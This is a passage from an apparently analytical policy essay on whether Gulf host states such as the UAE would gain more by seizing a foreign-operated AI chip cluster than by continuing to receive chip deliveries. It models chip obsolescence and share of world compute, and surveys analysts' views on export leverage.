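| 2030 | 77,000 | 2.9 million | 6.3 million |

The first delivery is almost four times the size of what is left of the seized cluster, and after three years the deliveries total 22 times as much. Over the same six years as before, the deliveries would perform about 25 times as many operations.

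The advantage is smaller if the host cares about its share of world compute, because the deliveries lose value too. The first has 3.5 times the cluster's original compute but arrives in a world with 2.5 times as much, so it is worth about 1.4 times the seized cluster. Each later one is 1.7 times as large as the last, but the world stock has again grown 2.5-fold, so it is worth only 68 percent as much. Even if the deliveries never ended, they would be worth

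1.4 ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 4.4 times the seized cluster.

A host may be able to use only some of the chips that arrive. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* describes a reported plan to let the UAE buy 500,000 chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. At that pace, the reference cluster equals one month's deliveries. If the host in the worked example can use only a fifth of each delivery, all future deliveries are worth about 0.9 times as much as the seized cluster when measured by share of world compute, and about 5 times as much when measured by output. A host that cared mainly about its rank would therefore gain slightly more from seizing the cluster than from continuing to receive deliveries.

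Doubt about whether promised chips will arrive lowers their value to the host, just as a smaller allotment would. The host's expected fraction is the fraction of the chips it can use multiplied by the probability that they will arrive. In the example, the deliveries are worth more than the cluster only if that expected fraction is above 23 percent measured by share, or above 4 percent measured by output. G42 has reason to doubt future deliveries, since its first license covered far fewer chips than it wanted and deliveries were slow.

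These thresholds leave out two factors that have opposite effects on the incentive to seize a cluster. A host already gets some benefit from a foreign-operated cluster, such as fees and access to part of its capacity, so it would gain less than the cluster's full value by seizing it. But the host would have to pay for new chips, perhaps $4 billion for 40,000 Rubins with their racks, while the seized ones are free.

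The host's incentive to seize the cluster also depends on how long the promised deliveries last. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) reports that the UAE's quota would run through 2027, with a possible extension to 2030. If both sides knew that no deliveries would follow, the host would have none left to lose by seizing the cluster once the last one arrived.

### Analysts' views on overseas compute

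Analysts have mostly debated whether chip exports give Washington or the host country more leverage, and few consider how fast the chips lose value. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) come closest in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, where they call the threat to cut off future licenses Washington's strongest tool for enforcing its terms, because AI chips need replacing after three to five years. They were writing about security agreements, but the same reasoning applies to a seizure.

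The suggested timescale is too slow for a host that cares about its share of world compute, because that share halves in about nine months. It is probably too fast for a host that cares about output, since about three-quarters of the chips should still work after five years. The threat therefore works sooner than suggested on an ambitious host, and later on one with modest needs.

Egan, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that the UAE may resist American security requirements, but that accepting them is probably its best option because it has no other supplier while China cannot meet even its own demand for chips. Egan calls compute the "most durable component" of the AI supply chain because countries seldom replace whole data centers to change suppliers. This describes a country's dependence on its supplier, which does not vary with how long any one chip stays competitive.

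Several others expect American supply to bind the Gulf states to Washington:

- Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025), in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, expect the deals to deepen the region's reliance on American hardware and software, provided that Washington enforces tight security.
- Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* sees a chance to anchor the Gulf states in the American technology orbit.
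- Soliman (2025), of the Middle East Institute, warns that China would fill the gap if Washington turned away from them.
- Kody McKinley, in War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025), wants contracts that automatically reduce a partner's compute quota after a violation and restore it once the partner has fixed the problem. He considers American leverage real but fragile.

None of the four bases the argument on obsolescence. CNAS (2026) adds that the chip shortage gives the United States greater leverage. A shortage raises the value of future deliveries, but also of the chips already in the host's territory.

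Other analysts think large overseas clusters are risky even when the host depends on American supply. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, argues that a host's sovereignty over physical assets may override American influence. Washington can revoke licenses, but it usually does so only after the damage is done, and suffers politically and financially as a result. Chavez also warns that Gulf money could make American AI companies dependent on the hosts. Chavez bases the argument on who controls the site and the money, without considering the age of the chips.

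In ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues more directly that the hosts can cut the power at any time, or threaten to, and asks whether they could also take the chips. In *America Makes AI Chip Diffusion Deal with UAE and KSA*, a longer version of the essay, he argues that the clusters would give the hosts leverage even if Americans kept physical and digital control. He does not discuss how that leverage would change as the chips aged. A threat to cut the power weakens as the cluster becomes a smaller part of its owner's fleet, but new shipments to the same site would restore the leverage.

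According to a Just Security article, Washington could limit licenses if a Gulf state broke the terms. The Gulf states could freeze payments, turn to Chinese suppliers or "even try to seize control of the chips", particularly if AI became so important that they felt they had to control it. The article does not address how long seized chips would stay valuable.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy are also partly skeptics. In *Don’t Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (2025), they compare relying on offshored AI infrastructure to America's old dependence on Gulf oil, and propose limiting Emirati companies to enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. CSIS expects "asymmetric interdependence", in which Washington relies on Gulf energy and the Gulf relies on American technology. It notes that compute, unlike oil, has several chokepoints, which makes an oil-style embargo harder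 for either side. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls America's lead in data centers fragile, because power and permitting constraints are tightening at home while Gulf states court developers.

The limits analysts propose can also become outdated. In May 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy judged that more than about 400,000 H100e over two years would put Gulf companies on track to build frontier-scale data centers. That was twice the size of the largest site at the time, but by November 2026 it was little more than a quarter of the size of the largest site.

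### When losing new chips would not deter a seizure

The worked example supports the deterrence argument for a host that wants its compute to keep growing, can use much of what arrives, and expects deliveries to continue. The argument is weaker in four situations.

Measured by share of world compute, the cluster delivers 38 percent of its lifetime value in the first six months. If AI were advancing so fast that those months settled a conflict, a host might not care about chips due in 2028. A host would have more reason to seize the cluster for use against a neighbor with little compute, for instance in a short cyber campaign, than for a general race. The cluster starts with only 0.5 percent of world compute, and in a general race the leading developers would have far more chips during the same months.

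A host that no longer receives chips, or expects to lose them whatever it does, has no future deliveries to lose by seizing a cluster. Washington could therefore weaken its deterrent by cutting off all deliveries over a smaller dispute. McKinley's contracts would avoid this problem, because the host could still recover its full quota by complying. The July 2026 rule works less well as a bargaining tool. Just Security argues that the rule gave away American control over compute for little in return, and that the UAE made no new security commitments. Washington can still withdraw the access it granted, but it has fewer lesser penalties to try first.

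If the host's aim is to deny the cluster to its owner, it doesn't need to use the chips, so their obsolescence in its hands doesn't matter. It might not need to seize them either, since cutting the power would also stop the work. The harm to the owner shrinks as its compute elsewhere grows. If OpenAI had owned the reference cluster, the share of its compute lost to a seizure would have fallen from about 6 percent to 1.4 percent within a year. Losing a site such as Stargate UAE, at its projected size of 2 million H100e, would be far more serious, especially during a shortage.

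**The state needs computing only for routine domestic work.** Once a government has enough computing to translate documents and run its ministries, further deliveries add little, so the threat of losing them is weak. The seized chips could do this work for years with open-weight models. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* relays a warning that infrastructure built abroad with American support could run Chinese models, so a host would not need American AI companies to use it. Just Security finds that most new Gulf deals apply existing technology, such as banking tools from G42 and Santander, rather than developing frontier AI.

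However, a state with needs this modest could usually meet them with a small legal purchase, at far less risk than a seizure. The UAE also wants more than this. *America holds the chips. The UAE intends to run the region’s AI anyway*, by an Emirati writer in the Washington Examiner, describes a plan to become the place where the whole region rents compute. Such a business needs new chips and foreign customers, and the UAE would probably lose both if it seized a cluster.

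A seizure would also expose the UAE to losses that do not shrink as the chips age. Microsoft's agreement with G42 provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London, according to Chavez. Washington could also try to freeze the stock of Emirati direct investment in the United States, which Mowshowitz puts at $38 billion. That is about 19 times the price of 40,000 B300s at $50,000 per chip, including racks. Skilled workers might also leave. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI talent was educated there.

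### Why a holder should use the chips at once

If the cluster's value is measured by its share of world compute, leaving it idle for the first three months would waste about a fifth of its lifetime value, and leaving it idle for the first year would waste 62 percent. If value is measured by output over a fixed six years, the same delays would waste about 5 and 19 percent. A state planning a seizure for competitive reasons would therefore want its operators, models and first tasks ready beforehand.

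Storing the chips for a future crisis would save little. If storage prevented every failure for two years, the holder would have 0.08 percent of world compute, compared with 0.07 percent if it had used the cluster and lost chips at the usual rate. Its share would shrink greatly either way, and storing the chips would mean giving up two years of work.

The holder of a seized cluster can still have good reason to wait for better training methods, as can anyone with a fixed stock of chips, but can run inference or fine-tune open models in the meantime.

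A host that wanted to trade the cluster back for renewed deliveries would also do better to negotiate early. Once Rubin shipped, the owner could match the cluster's arithmetic throughput with about 11,400 new chips instead of 40,000, so it would have less reason to make concessions to get the old ones back.

The incentive to seize a cluster is greatest just after a large shipment of new chips, when the chips on site are most valuable and the next delivery is furthest away. A supplier worried about seizure could send smaller shipments more often, so that a host who seized the cluster would always lose a delivery due within a few months.
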